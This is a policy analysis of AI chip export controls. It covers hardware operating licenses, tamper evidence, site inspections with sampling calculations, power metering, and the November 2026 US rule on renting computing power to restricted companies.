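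The enclosure has to let out the chip's heat, and the guarantee processor must not slow the data down too much. Ansari found no published answer to how much this would reduce performance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a rough limit for an acceptable increase in cost of 1 to 2% in ordinary conditions and 5% if regulations require the device. Petrie and Aarne also suggest a faster route: replacing the network card that handles a chip's outside traffic with one that does the guarantee processor's work. Amazon already replaces the network cards in some Nvidia systems with its own. But an attacker can separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one, so a retrofit would also need a good enclosure.

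The cheapest design reuses the H100's built-in counters. A license would set a maximum for one counter, and added logic would act when the counter reached it. Petrie's firmware version also relies on what the chip already measures. Ansari considers the counters the weakest of the three designs against a determined owner. He would use them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and save enclosed guarantee processors for agreements between states.

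That leaves out the Johor company, which is not a state but may not cooperate. A firmware license would probably be enough against a reseller with no hardware laboratory, but if the buyer is a well-funded AI developer in Shenzhen, the chips would need something closer to the security blocks or the FlexHEG enclosure.

### How soon chips could have these functions

In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for the firmware version would take about three months and a more robust one about six. In the best case, makers could have added it to new and already sold chips within a year. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary protections, although it is unclear how much protected memory is free for recording used licenses. But the H100 accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the project needs Nvidia's cooperation. In August 2025, Nvidia was still publicly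 denying that its chips contained a kill switch and arguing against adding one. Nvidia's unwillingness, more than the engineering, has probably been the main obstacle to the firmware version.

New hardware would take much longer. Development would take an estimated 18 months to four years, and the chips would need another four years to spread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar figure. They allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering for the most advanced AI, a range based on the research institute Epoch AI's analysis of Nvidia's sales. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the maker starts work. If Nvidia started in January 2027, new chips with these functions would take over between late 2030 and late 2034. The change would take longer if growth in computing power slowed,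 because old chips would stay useful for more years. The older chips would also keep working without a license.

The prototypes are at an early stage. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes work under way on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts and costing less than $5,000 a unit, which was not meant to satisfy all the security requirements. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a FlexHEG prototype that monitors a chip by measuring its power use in fine detail. That helps with observing a chip, but it does not show that a guarantee processor can lock one or that the enclosure would withstand an attack. In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as plausible mechanisms without working prototypes. The location check is much further along than off-switches, as developers have already demonstrated it on an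 H100.

### What time and possession allow an owner to do

An operator can often cut off an attacker who comes in over a network, but a new owner who has the chip in hand can keep attacking it until the money runs out. The owner can also ruin some chips to learn how the others work, without anyone else noticing. The threat from a working method depends on how much time and money it takes to repeat. A method that takes a specialist a month for each chip is of little use to someone who wants to train a large model, while a program that unlocks each chip in a minute would make the control useless. Petrie therefore gives priority to stopping cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips.

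How much protection the chips need depends on who has them. CNAS distinguishes between settings where owners are minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. Minimally adversarial owners might include a reseller or a small AI company that would run unlicensed chips if it were easy but can't alter the hardware. Signed firmware and protection against reinstalling old versions would stop most of these owners, unless someone else published an easy way around those protections.

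The main opponent Petrie has in mind is a secret project outside government with hardware experts and a budget of about $1 billion. He wants to prevent such a project from using more than 10,000 chips. For 10,000 chips, that budget is $100,000 per chip, although part of it would have to pay for the chips themselves. A defense that adds only a few thousand dollars of work per chip would not stop such a project. Having to alter thousands of tiny circuits on every chip might stop it, if the estimate of the difficulty is right, but no one has tested that estimate on a real chip with these blocks.

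A state that acts openly is harder to resist. It may employ people who helped design or make the chips, it may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography, and it does not have to hide its laboratories. Petrie calls resistance to this adversary an ambitious goal. The nearest existing products are small processors that protect secret keys, in enclosures that respond to tampering. According to Petrie and Aarne, IBM and the company Private Machines sell four such devices with the highest rating under the American standard FIPS 140. No one has publicly broken these devices, although someone broke an older IBM model, and it is unclear how well they would resist a state. AI chips also run much hotter, which makes them harder to enclose.

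No design described so far gives good reason to expect an operating license to restrict a capable state forever. It might delay the state for months or years and raise the cost of each chip it unlocks. This may be worthwhile, especially if the seized chips will soon be out of date. But a government that relies on the delay should assume it will end without warning, because a state that has learned to unlock the chips has no reason to announce it.

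### Traces of tampering

Ansari argues that tamper-evident hardware is a more suitable standard than tamper-proof hardware. He compares this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has misused nuclear material rather than trying to make misuse physically impossible.

Tamper-evident enclosures are also simpler, since they probably don't need a battery or a way to destroy the chip. A false alarm leads to an inspection, rather than destroying the chip as it would in an enclosure that blows the chip's fuses. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear materials. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doing so on a large share of the chips in a data center, under the cameras, would be much harder to hide.

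Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose the Johor company has tampered with 100 of its 1,000 chips and the seals always reveal tampering. An inspector who picks 30 chips at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one that was altered. If the company has tampered with only ten, the chance falls to about 26%. Spot checks therefore work well against tampering on the scale that matters for training large models, but they would probably miss a few altered chips.

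All of this depends on an inspector having access to the chips. The buyer in Shenzhen does not care whether the seals are broken, because no American inspector will see them. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper-evident hardware sufficient to prove what a chip did in the past, but want an enclosure that disables the chip to guarantee what it will do in the future. An operating license is mostly meant to control future use, so seals can support it only while the owner still wants something from the issuer or the maker, such as the next license or the next delivery.

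### Nvidia's objection, and the replies to it

In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and urged American policymakers not to require them. It said such features would be a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A week earlier, the Chinese government had summoned the company over an American proposal to put tracking functions in exported chips, so Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure its Chinese customers.

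The security argument against operating licenses still needs an answer. Supporters of these licenses often avoid the term "kill switch", but Petrie and colleagues accept that a license for all use of a chip is in effect a remote off-switch. A single flaw or stolen key might therefore affect a very large number of lawful chips.

Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could issue licenses to everyone, which would make the control worthless, but could not stop any chips. If someone destroyed every copy of that key, lawful chips would stop because no one could renew their licenses. A long attack on the issuer's service would have the same effect. Stealing the maker's firmware key would be more dangerous, because the thief could sign firmware that disables a chip, although they would still have to get it installed. That risk exists today, without any operating licenses. Licensing adds the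 risks that the issuer fails and that a design fault makes chips reject valid licenses. Petrie thinks chip designers can manage such faults with the methods they already use for other parts of a chip.

One safeguard is to require signatures from several approvers. With *n* approvers and *k* required signatures, a thief has to steal *k* keys to forge a license, and *n* − *k* + 1 approvers have to refuse or fail before lawful chips stop. Petrie mentions a two-thirds threshold as a possibility in his firmware design. With nine approvers and six required signatures, forging a license takes six keys and blocking one takes four approvers. If all nine had to sign, forging would be harder, but a single approver could stop every chip. Backup copies of each key and separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage further. Including approvers from several countries might also ease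 buyer states' objections, which are mostly about who holds this power.

Petrie and colleagues also want the FlexHEG hardware and software to be fully open source, so that outsiders can look for backdoors. Petrie and Aarne would compare the published design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. These checks would be better evidence against a secret backdoor than a company's assurance. But Petrie and Aarne also note that makers of tamper-resistant hardware commonly keep their methods secret, because physical defenses are easier to break than good cryptography. Publishing the enclosure's design would give up that secrecy, so the enclosure would have to resist attackers who have read the plans.

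A third proposal would slow the chip down instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a design from the research organization RAND in which a chip without a license runs at 1% of its normal performance. For most lawful users, this would hardly be better than a shutdown. If the Johor company lost its licenses through no fault of its own, its 1,000 chips would do the work of ten.

The baseline rules that Petrie and colleagues suggest would protect lawful users better. A chip without a license could still work at full speed in a small cluster, or run models that the authorities had approved as safe. A hospital with two servers might not notice an outage at the license issuer. But the same rules would apply to smuggled chips, so a buyer in Shenzhen could use them on a small scale. Owners would also have no reason to accept a stricter baseline later, so a loophole in the original could be permanent.

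Nvidia's objection is strongest against a system where one issuer must renew every chip's license every few days. It has less force if licenses last for weeks, several approvers share the power to sign, and small users can keep operating without licenses. But each of these changes also makes the control weaker or slower against smugglers. No one has yet shown a design that fully protects lawful owners from an issuer's failure and still stops diverted chips quickly.

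### Representative Foster's planned bill

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. Each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. The bill would be stricter than the Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors and which would only let the authorities find out where chips are.

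Infobae does not say who would issue the licenses, how long they would last or what "connecting" means. If a chip had to verify its license only when it joined a network, a chip already running might continue after its permission was withdrawn, a problem that a countdown inside the chip would avoid.

Foster also says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the Chip Security Act's requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and the conversation he describes was about locating chips, which is technically much easier than locking them. If his bill became law in 2027, Nvidia could at best put a firmware version on chips like the H100 soon afterward. Owners would have to install it, and those with smuggled chips would have no reason to.

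## Inspections, export licenses and meters at the data center

The 1,000 H100s in Johor have no built-in operating license, but an export license can set conditions on the data center that houses them. Before approving the sale, the US government can require the company to guard the site, keep records and admit inspectors. None of these conditions requires special functions in the chips.

### Export licenses with conditions on the site

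In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its Validated End User program to data centers. Once an operator passed a thorough review, exporters could ship chips to it without a separate license for each sale. According to BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would vet each applicant, and the export regulations would list every approved data center by name and location. The program covered countries where AI chips already needed a license, including parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. It excluded China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

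Under the rule (Federal Register, 2024), operators had to list their current and potential customers in their applications and describe any dealings with organizations on American sanctions lists. They had to explain how they would secure the building, which employees could enter it or log in, and what activity they would record. They also needed a plan stating how much computing power each intended use required. An inspector could later compare this plan with billing records and electricity meter readings.

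If BIS approved the application, it sent the operator a letter with conditions based on that operator's risks. The rule's examples include barring people who work for listed organizations, limiting the computing power supplied to certain countries, and admitting American inspectors. The operator had to report to BIS twice a year and could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites. An official said the program would also limit how many chips each data center could receive, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*.

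From the start, an operator could not meet all the program's requirements alone, because the host country's government had to assure the U.S. government that the technology would be safe and secure.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule split the program in two, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get one authorization to build data centers in most of the world, if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and those allied countries. Other companies could get an authorization for specified locations, up to a specified size. The split also accounted for the fact that several companies may share control of a data center. One may own the building while others guard it, own the servers or decide who logs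 in, and a license that binds only the building's owner would not cover those other companies.

The program did not last. In May 2025, BIS said that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which left doubts about the parts that restated older guidance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November 2026 rule removes the program, according to two law firms, in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), although BIS (2026) did not mention the program when it announced the rule. The same rule introduced the license requirement for Malaysia, so the Johor company came under American licensing just as the program that might have simplified its purchases ended. Its suppliers have to apply for ordinary licenses, to which BIS can attach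 similar conditions.

### Approved companies in the Gulf

In the United Arab Emirates, US approval for AI chip exports now depends more on the company than on the data center. In July 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced a better export status for the country and cited the country's support for American national security. AI chips still need a license there unless the recipient and all the end users are on an approved list. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) says the list covers government agencies, eight American companies and their subsidiaries, and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. Freifeld reported for Reuters that these companies no longer need licenses for AI chips and servers. The November rule also has an exception for preapproved recipients in the UAE, according to Holland & Knight.

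G42 and Core42's approval lasts only 270 days and expires on April 6, 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To stay on the list, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS, which will consider their ability to comply and their record so far.

Other reported terms concern money and suppliers. The UAE has promised to match its AI projects at home with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). G42, which used to work with the Chinese company Huawei, agreed in a $1.5 billion deal with Microsoft in 2024 to use American technology instead of Chinese. Terms like these give the US government influence over a company's owners, but a company can maintain good relations with the government and still lose track of a server. Someone has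 to count the chips to find out whether any are missing.

### How an inspector finds missing chips

An inspection compares a list with what is in the racks. In Johor, it could go as follows:

1. The company declares its inventory: the serial number of every chip and the server and rack that hold it, with spares and repairs listed separately.
2. The inspector compares this inventory with the seller's shipping records. Otherwise a chip that the company left off its own list would never come up for checking.
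3. She announces her visit at short notice and draws a random sample of entries only after she arrives.
4. At each rack, she compares the chip's serial number with the list.
5. She reports which chips she found, which were missing and which were in the wrong place, and the company responds.

Inspectors should give too little notice for the company to bring diverted chips back. A company with a week to prepare could borrow servers from a neighbor, but the borrowed chips would have the wrong serial numbers. It could also leave the chips in place until the inspectors have seen them and then move them, as the smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian case did. One visit soon after delivery is therefore weak evidence about where the chips will be a year later.

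Serial numbers are hard to check reliably. The label on a server's case is easy to read but also easy to copy, and reading the label on a chip usually means shutting down the machine and removing parts. Software can display the number in seconds, but the operator controls the software and could make it display a false one. The inspector would do better to have each chip sign a new random number, as in a location check. She could then stand beside the rack and have the server unplugged to confirm that the signature came from that server.

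Suppose 50 of the 1,000 chips are missing and the inspector draws 60 entries at random. The chance that the first entry is for a chip still in place is 950 in 1,000. If it is, 949 of the remaining 999 entries are also for chips in place, and so on through the sixtieth draw. The chance that she draws no missing chip at all is:

950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 891/941 ≈ 0.042

She therefore has about a 96% chance of drawing at least one missing chip. The chance depends heavily on how many are gone:

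| Chips missing out of 1,000 | 30 entries checked | 60 entries checked | 120 entries checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 46% | 72% |
| 50 | 79% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 80 | 92% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

An inspector would need to check about 258 entries to have a 95% chance of noticing that ten chips are missing, and 950 entries to have the same chance if only one is missing.

These figures hold only if she draws individual chips. Suppose the company has sold six complete servers, or 48 chips. To save time, an inspector might pick eight of the 125 servers on the list and check all 64 chips in them, but her chance of picking at least one missing server is only about 33%. If she instead draws 60 chips individually, they will be spread over about 49 servers, and her chance rises to about 95%. Visiting more servers takes more work, but it is worth doing because smugglers are likely to sell whole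 servers.

A chip can be missing for reasons other than smuggling. Chips fail, and the maker may send a replacement with a different serial number. Staff also move servers without updating the list. The company should be able to produce repair papers that match the maker's records. If they don't match, the inspector can check more entries or count every chip.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends an investigation whenever there is reason to suspect a violation, and penalties if it is confirmed. BIS can refuse the company further licenses or add it to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign organizations. But American officials have no police powers in Malaysia, so only the Malaysian authorities could search another warehouse or seize the remaining chips.

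### Visits and video calls

In a remote inspection, an auditor watches live video and tells a person at the site where to point the camera. This costs less than a visit, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a remote inspection is easier to stage and that an operator could use AI to fake the video. The paper would reserve visits mainly for high-risk exports. Location checks could run all the time, and a suspicious result would lead to a video call or a visit.

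The auditor can make staging harder by choosing the racks during the call. She could also ask the technician to switch off a particular server while she checks whether its eight chips stop signing her requests. A video recorded in advance would fail this test. A better-prepared smuggler might have an accomplice in Shenzhen switch off the real chips at the same moment, so the auditor should also run a location check beforehand.

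Even with these tests, a remote inspector sees only what someone points the camera at. An inspector on site can notice that a hall is hotter than it should be, ask a cleaner about last week's delivery, or open a door that was not on the planned tour. A visit is probably worth the travel cost when 1,000 chips are going to a new company with unknown owners.

### Who makes the visits

BIS struggles to carry out the checks it is already responsible for. As of July 2026, its main problems were a relatively small budget and outdated technology, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but this would still leave it short of resources. BIS did not say in its November announcement how many officers it has abroad to check compliance, although the new rule adds five countries to their work.

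The roughly 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia has enrolled in Fleet Intelligence would fill 100 data centers the size of the one in Johor. Inspecting each site twice a year would take 200 visits. If each visit took one officer a week, including travel and the report, the work would occupy about four officers full time. That seems affordable, but Nvidia has sold far more than 100,000 chips, and large sites would take longer than a week.

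BIS could share the work with exporters or independent auditors. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet, though IAPS has proposed one. Auditors chosen and paid by the operator would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS would probably have to assign them itself or recheck some of their work.

Nvidia already visits some customers. On November 30, 2026, it said that it would continue "post-shipment verifications at customer sites" to make sure that its products stay where they are allowed, but it didn't say how many visits it makes. Nvidia is well placed to inspect because it knows its hardware and can check what it finds against its sales records. But it would be inspecting its own customers, and could lose future sales if it found a violation. For now, political pressure gives it a reason to be strict. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day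 before Huang's testimony*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face House committees the day after the statement, amid questions about whether the company's chips had reached China illegally.

### What power and cooling reveal

Between visits, the electricity meter gives a rough idea of how many chips are running. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the 125 servers in Johor would draw about 1.25 megawatts, not counting the cooling equipment. If the meter shows half that for months, many of the servers are idle, switched off or gone. The theft of six servers would be harder to detect, because it would lower the reading by only 60 kilowatts, or about 5%, and ordinary changes in the workload could easily hide that.

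Cooling data provide a check on the meter, because nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. Removing 1.25 megawatts of heat takes about 30 liters of water a second if the water warms by 10°C as it passes through the site. An operator who falsified the power readings would have to falsify the flow and temperature readings to match. A simpler deception would be to leave the instruments alone and run old servers or electric heaters in place of the missing chips, at a cost lower than the value of those chips.

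Analysts can also estimate computation from the energy used, as Ansari notes. At full load for 30 days, the Johor servers would use about 900 megawatt-hours. To convert that into a number of operations, analysts need to know which chips are running and how efficiently, because a newer chip could do considerably more work with the same electricity. The result is approximate even if the operator is honest.

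The meter does not show which model the chips are training, or whether they are training one. Climate simulations, molecular research and financial modeling can also use a lot of power for long periods. According to Ansari, no published study reports how often a regulator relying on power readings alone would mistake such work for AI training, and he wants those error rates established before regulators base decisions on the readings. The meter also does not identify the customer. If a Chinese firm replaced a Malaysian university as the user of half the chips and ran similar work, the reading would hardly change, so a regulator would need customer identity checks to notice the switch.

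Malaysia may soon collect some of this information. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The two figures are more useful together. An operator that imported 1,000 H100s but used only enough power for 200 would have to explain where the others were. The authorities could check its answer against the power company's meter, which the operator does not control.

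### The host state, the operator and the chips that leave

Inspections and power meters work on old chips and on chips from any maker. An inspector can count Huawei processors as easily as Nvidia's, and a meter measures the power they draw whoever designed them. An American export license has a narrower reach, because an operator that buys only Chinese chips doesn't need one. But if the operator also wants American chips, the US government can set conditions on the whole site. The Validated End User program, for instance, required applicants to show how they would keep prohibited vendors out of their supply chain.

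Governments can also change these controls quickly. When the US government decided to restrict the renting of chips to Chinese companies, it published a rule that took effect the same day, whereas putting a new function into most of the world's AI chips would take years. But a government can drop a site-based control just as quickly. The Validated End User program for data centers lasted just over two years, and in that time the US government redesigned it once and left the redesign unenforced for 18 months. An operator that had paid for guards and record-keeping to qualify would have gained little from the expense.

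These controls don't work without the host state's consent. Malaysia, for example, can refuse to admit inspectors or decline to act on what they find. The US government's main response is to threaten future trade. Under the November rule, it may impose import restrictions or add organizations to the Entity List when a country tolerates evasion, according to The Vanguard USA. This threat is serious for a country that wants more American chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it expects to get.

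The operator's honesty matters most when no inspector is there. Even two two-day visits a year would leave 361 days without one, and most of the evidence about those days would be the operator's own logs and customer records. An inspector can compare these with records that others keep, such as Nvidia's shipping lists and the power company's bills. That might expose an invented inventory, but not a false name in the customer list.

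If the company sells 80 chips to a buyer in Shenzhen, its license conditions still bind the company but not the buyer. The chips will run normally in their new racks, and the electricity they use will be recorded on someone else's meter.

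## Rules on who may rent computing power

Location checks and physical inspections can miss a change in who uses a chip, because the chip doesn't have to move. Suppose a Malaysian university gives up 400 of the 1,000 H100s in Johor, and a Singapore company with a parent in Hangzhou rents them the next day. The chips would still respond to the landmark server in 1 millisecond, whether their user is in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou, and an inspector would still find every serial number in its place.

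An operating license like Petrie's would not detect the change either, because it identifies a chip, not a customer. A chip that signs a record of its work, as in the FlexHEG design, could show that someone had started a large training run, but not who was paying for it or who owned the paying company. Governments that want to control who uses a chip remotely therefore depend mostly on the operator.

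### What the operator can find out

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and coauthors, 2024) argues for using companies that rent out computing power as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. These operators would protect the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers do, and act against customers who break the rules. Verification would mean identifying each customer, classifying its workload, and counting the computing power it uses. A government can supervise a few large operators more easily than all of their customers, and the operators already collect much of the necessary information for billing.

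A customer's registered name, company number and payment details identify the company that signed the contract. American rules also depend on where that company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so an operator has to trace the ownership upward. For example, a customer registered in Singapore might belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a group headquartered in Hangzhou. An operator that checked only the first two companies would miss the connection to China.

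Some countries do not publish the names of companies' owners, so the operator may have to ask the customer for documents. A dishonest customer can name a front man as the owner, but the operator might still notice that another company pays the bills or that another company's engineers use the accounts. The operator also has to repeat the check from time to time, because another company can buy the customer during the contract.

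Resellers make it harder to identify who is using the chips. If the Johor company rents 400 chips to a reseller, only the reseller may know who logs in. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle operators to that information.

An operator can measure a customer's use in chip-hours. One chip working for one hour is one chip-hour, so a customer that uses 400 chips around the clock for 30 days uses 288,000 chip-hours, the same total as a customer that uses 1,000 chips around the clock for 12 days. Because the total doesn't distinguish these cases, the operator also needs to record how many chips each customer had at any one time.

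An operator can cancel a customer's jobs and block its logins within minutes, while an operating license may take days to expire and an inspector may take days to arrive. But the operator has to be willing to lose the business. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 400 chips bring in about $7 million a year, which gives the Johor company a reason not to check too closely who owns its customer.

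### Telling AI training from other work

A customer may give its real name but lie about what it is doing. The operator can look for signs of training without reading the customer's data. A large training run typically keeps many chips busy for weeks, with the chips exchanging results in regular bursts, while a chatbot's chips are busier when more people are using it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already shows operators how hard each chip is working, although operators must interpret the pattern themselves.

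The software that Ansari describes was 95% accurate in tests at telling training runs from other jobs, but its usefulness depends on how common training is. Suppose an operator hosts 1,000 jobs a month, of which 20 are training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 19 of the 20 training runs, but also 49 of the other 980 jobs, so only about 28% of the flagged jobs will be training runs. The operator could use the flags to decide which customers to call, but they are not accurate enough to justify cutting anyone off automatically.

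Those tests did not cover disguised work. A customer could disguise a run by pausing it at irregular times, mixing in other work, or breaking it into short jobs under different accounts. Each of these slows the run somewhat, but a customer that cannot legally get the chips any other way may accept the delay. The tests also covered only ten model designs, and a new design might look different. For now, the 95% figure is evidence that the software can help an honest operator with mostly honest customers.

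### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, puts most of this work on operators and their suppliers. A supplier needs a license for AI chips if it knows they are going to a data center outside the United States that gives or will give restricted companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case.

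The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The license requirement applies above a total of 12 million. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) worked out how many units of common hardware it takes to exceed that:

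| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This limit is low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much each year without a license. Because this limit is a fixed number, operators will reach it with fewer chips as chips get faster.

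The 400 chips that the Hangzhou group's subsidiary rents in Johor total about 6.3 million TPP, well under the limit. If the operator rents another 400 to a company from Shanghai, the combined total is about 12.7 million. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the count as covering the access that restricted companies receive at a data center, which suggests that the operator would need a license before the second rental began. Katten describes the limit in terms of a single company. A careful operator would add the two rentals together. It would also reread the license under which it bought the chips, because that license named the intended customers and may forbid rentals of any size to new ones.

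### What suppliers and operators must do

Suppliers now have to find out who their customers' customers are. A firm that sells servers to a foreign data center should obtain the results of the data center's customer checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, the seller is presumed under the rule to know of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping. Data center operators that want more chips therefore have a strong reason to collect this information.

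The rule also covers chips already installed. If an operator starts providing restricted companies with more than the limit, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, one of the three acts that need a license, even though nobody has moved or sold a chip. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies whether or not the operator took part in the original import. A supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient about this in advance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

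Using an intermediary does not avoid the rule. A Malaysian AI company might rent 800 H100s in its own name and use them to train a model for a client in Shenzhen. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule requires a license in such a case, even if the client never logs in. The operator would have to ask what its customer does with the finished models, which goes well beyond checking who owns the customer.

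Operators that were already over the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS says those without one may "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant" computing power for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million limit.

Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts, are exempt because BIS considers them less dangerous. The exemption covers only systems designed and used exclusively for this purpose, not systems that generate new content. The arrangement must be reported to BIS, but confirming it is difficult. Training a recommender and training a language model are both AI training, so an operator could not distinguish them using software that only separates training from other work.

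The rule also leaves out data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. National Law Review concludes that the rule, as written, does not prevent a Chinese company from renting 800 H100s in Virginia, although the company would need a license to rent them in Johor. American companies' data centers abroad are not exempt, so those companies still have to count their Chinese customers' access.

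### A limit of half the data center

BIS says an older rule already covered some rentals. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send AI chips to another country "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now says the rule covers chips for a data center where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than 50% of the computing power. BIS encourages companies that broke this rule to report themselves.

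Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. An operator that met this requirement would pass the older 50% test but could still exceed the new limit of 12 million TPP, so operators have to check both. In a data center with 10,000 H100s, Chinese companies could rent 4,900 chips under Nvidia's limit, more than six times the number that triggers the new license requirement. A data center with 600 H100s could rent them all to a single Chinese company without reaching 12 million TPP, but it would fail the 50% test.

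BIS's earlier guidance makes it harder to believe that the older rule always had this meaning. In May 2025, BIS said that supplying chips to data centers that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A red flag calls for further checks. If renting most of a data center to a Chinese company had clearly required a license since 2023, that guidance would have been an obvious place to say so. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable".

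### Splitting the work among several operators

The new limit applies to each data center separately, so a customer can stay below it by using several. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators. Each operator would provide about 11.1 million TPP and need no license under the new rule, but the company would have 2,800 chips with a combined TPP of more than three and a half times the limit.

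The rule partly anticipates this. It adds up access across linked data centers, meaning sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and a digital link between them is enough. This stops one operator from dividing a large contract among its own connected buildings. The rule is less clear about what happens if the customer links four operators' sites through its own software. Each operator would see traffic leaving its building but might not know that three others were serving the same customer. To add the contracts together, someone would need all four operators' records, each naming the same parent company. BIS can also tell an individual company that it needs a license for particular chips, but only after BIS has worked out what the customer is doing.

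Splitting a single training run across distant sites slows it down, because chips in different cities exchange results much more slowly than chips in one building and must wait for them. Engineers have reduced this delay with training methods in which distant groups of chips exchange results only occasionally. Other work can be split with almost no slowdown. For example, a company can test different model designs at different sites, or answer its users' questions from all of them, with little communication between sites.

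The limit also does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year gets 8,400 chip-months of computation and stays under the limit, while one that rents 800 for a month exceeds it with less than a tenth as much. A limit on the total computation used by each parent company would fit the rule's purpose better, but enforcing it would require operators to share their records.

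### Whether BIS can regulate renting

In January 2009, BIS advised companies that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS issued the November rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale says the rule appears to be an attempt to expand BIS's authority under that act, and doubts that the act supports all of the rule.

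BIS's legal position is probably strongest for new shipments. It has long required licenses for some exports because of how the buyer will use them, and a data center's choice of customers can be seen as a kind of use. The position is weaker for chips that were already in Johor before the rule existed. Operators that want to continue existing services must get a license, but WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the license would lift. In practice, the threat of future export restrictions may matter more than the legal question, because an operator that needs the next generation of chips has little reason to challenge BIS's authority in court.

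BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have settled the matter by giving it power over access through cloud services. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. A company challenging the rule could argue that BIS would not have asked Congress for a power it already had. BIS could answer that it only wanted Congress to remove any doubt.

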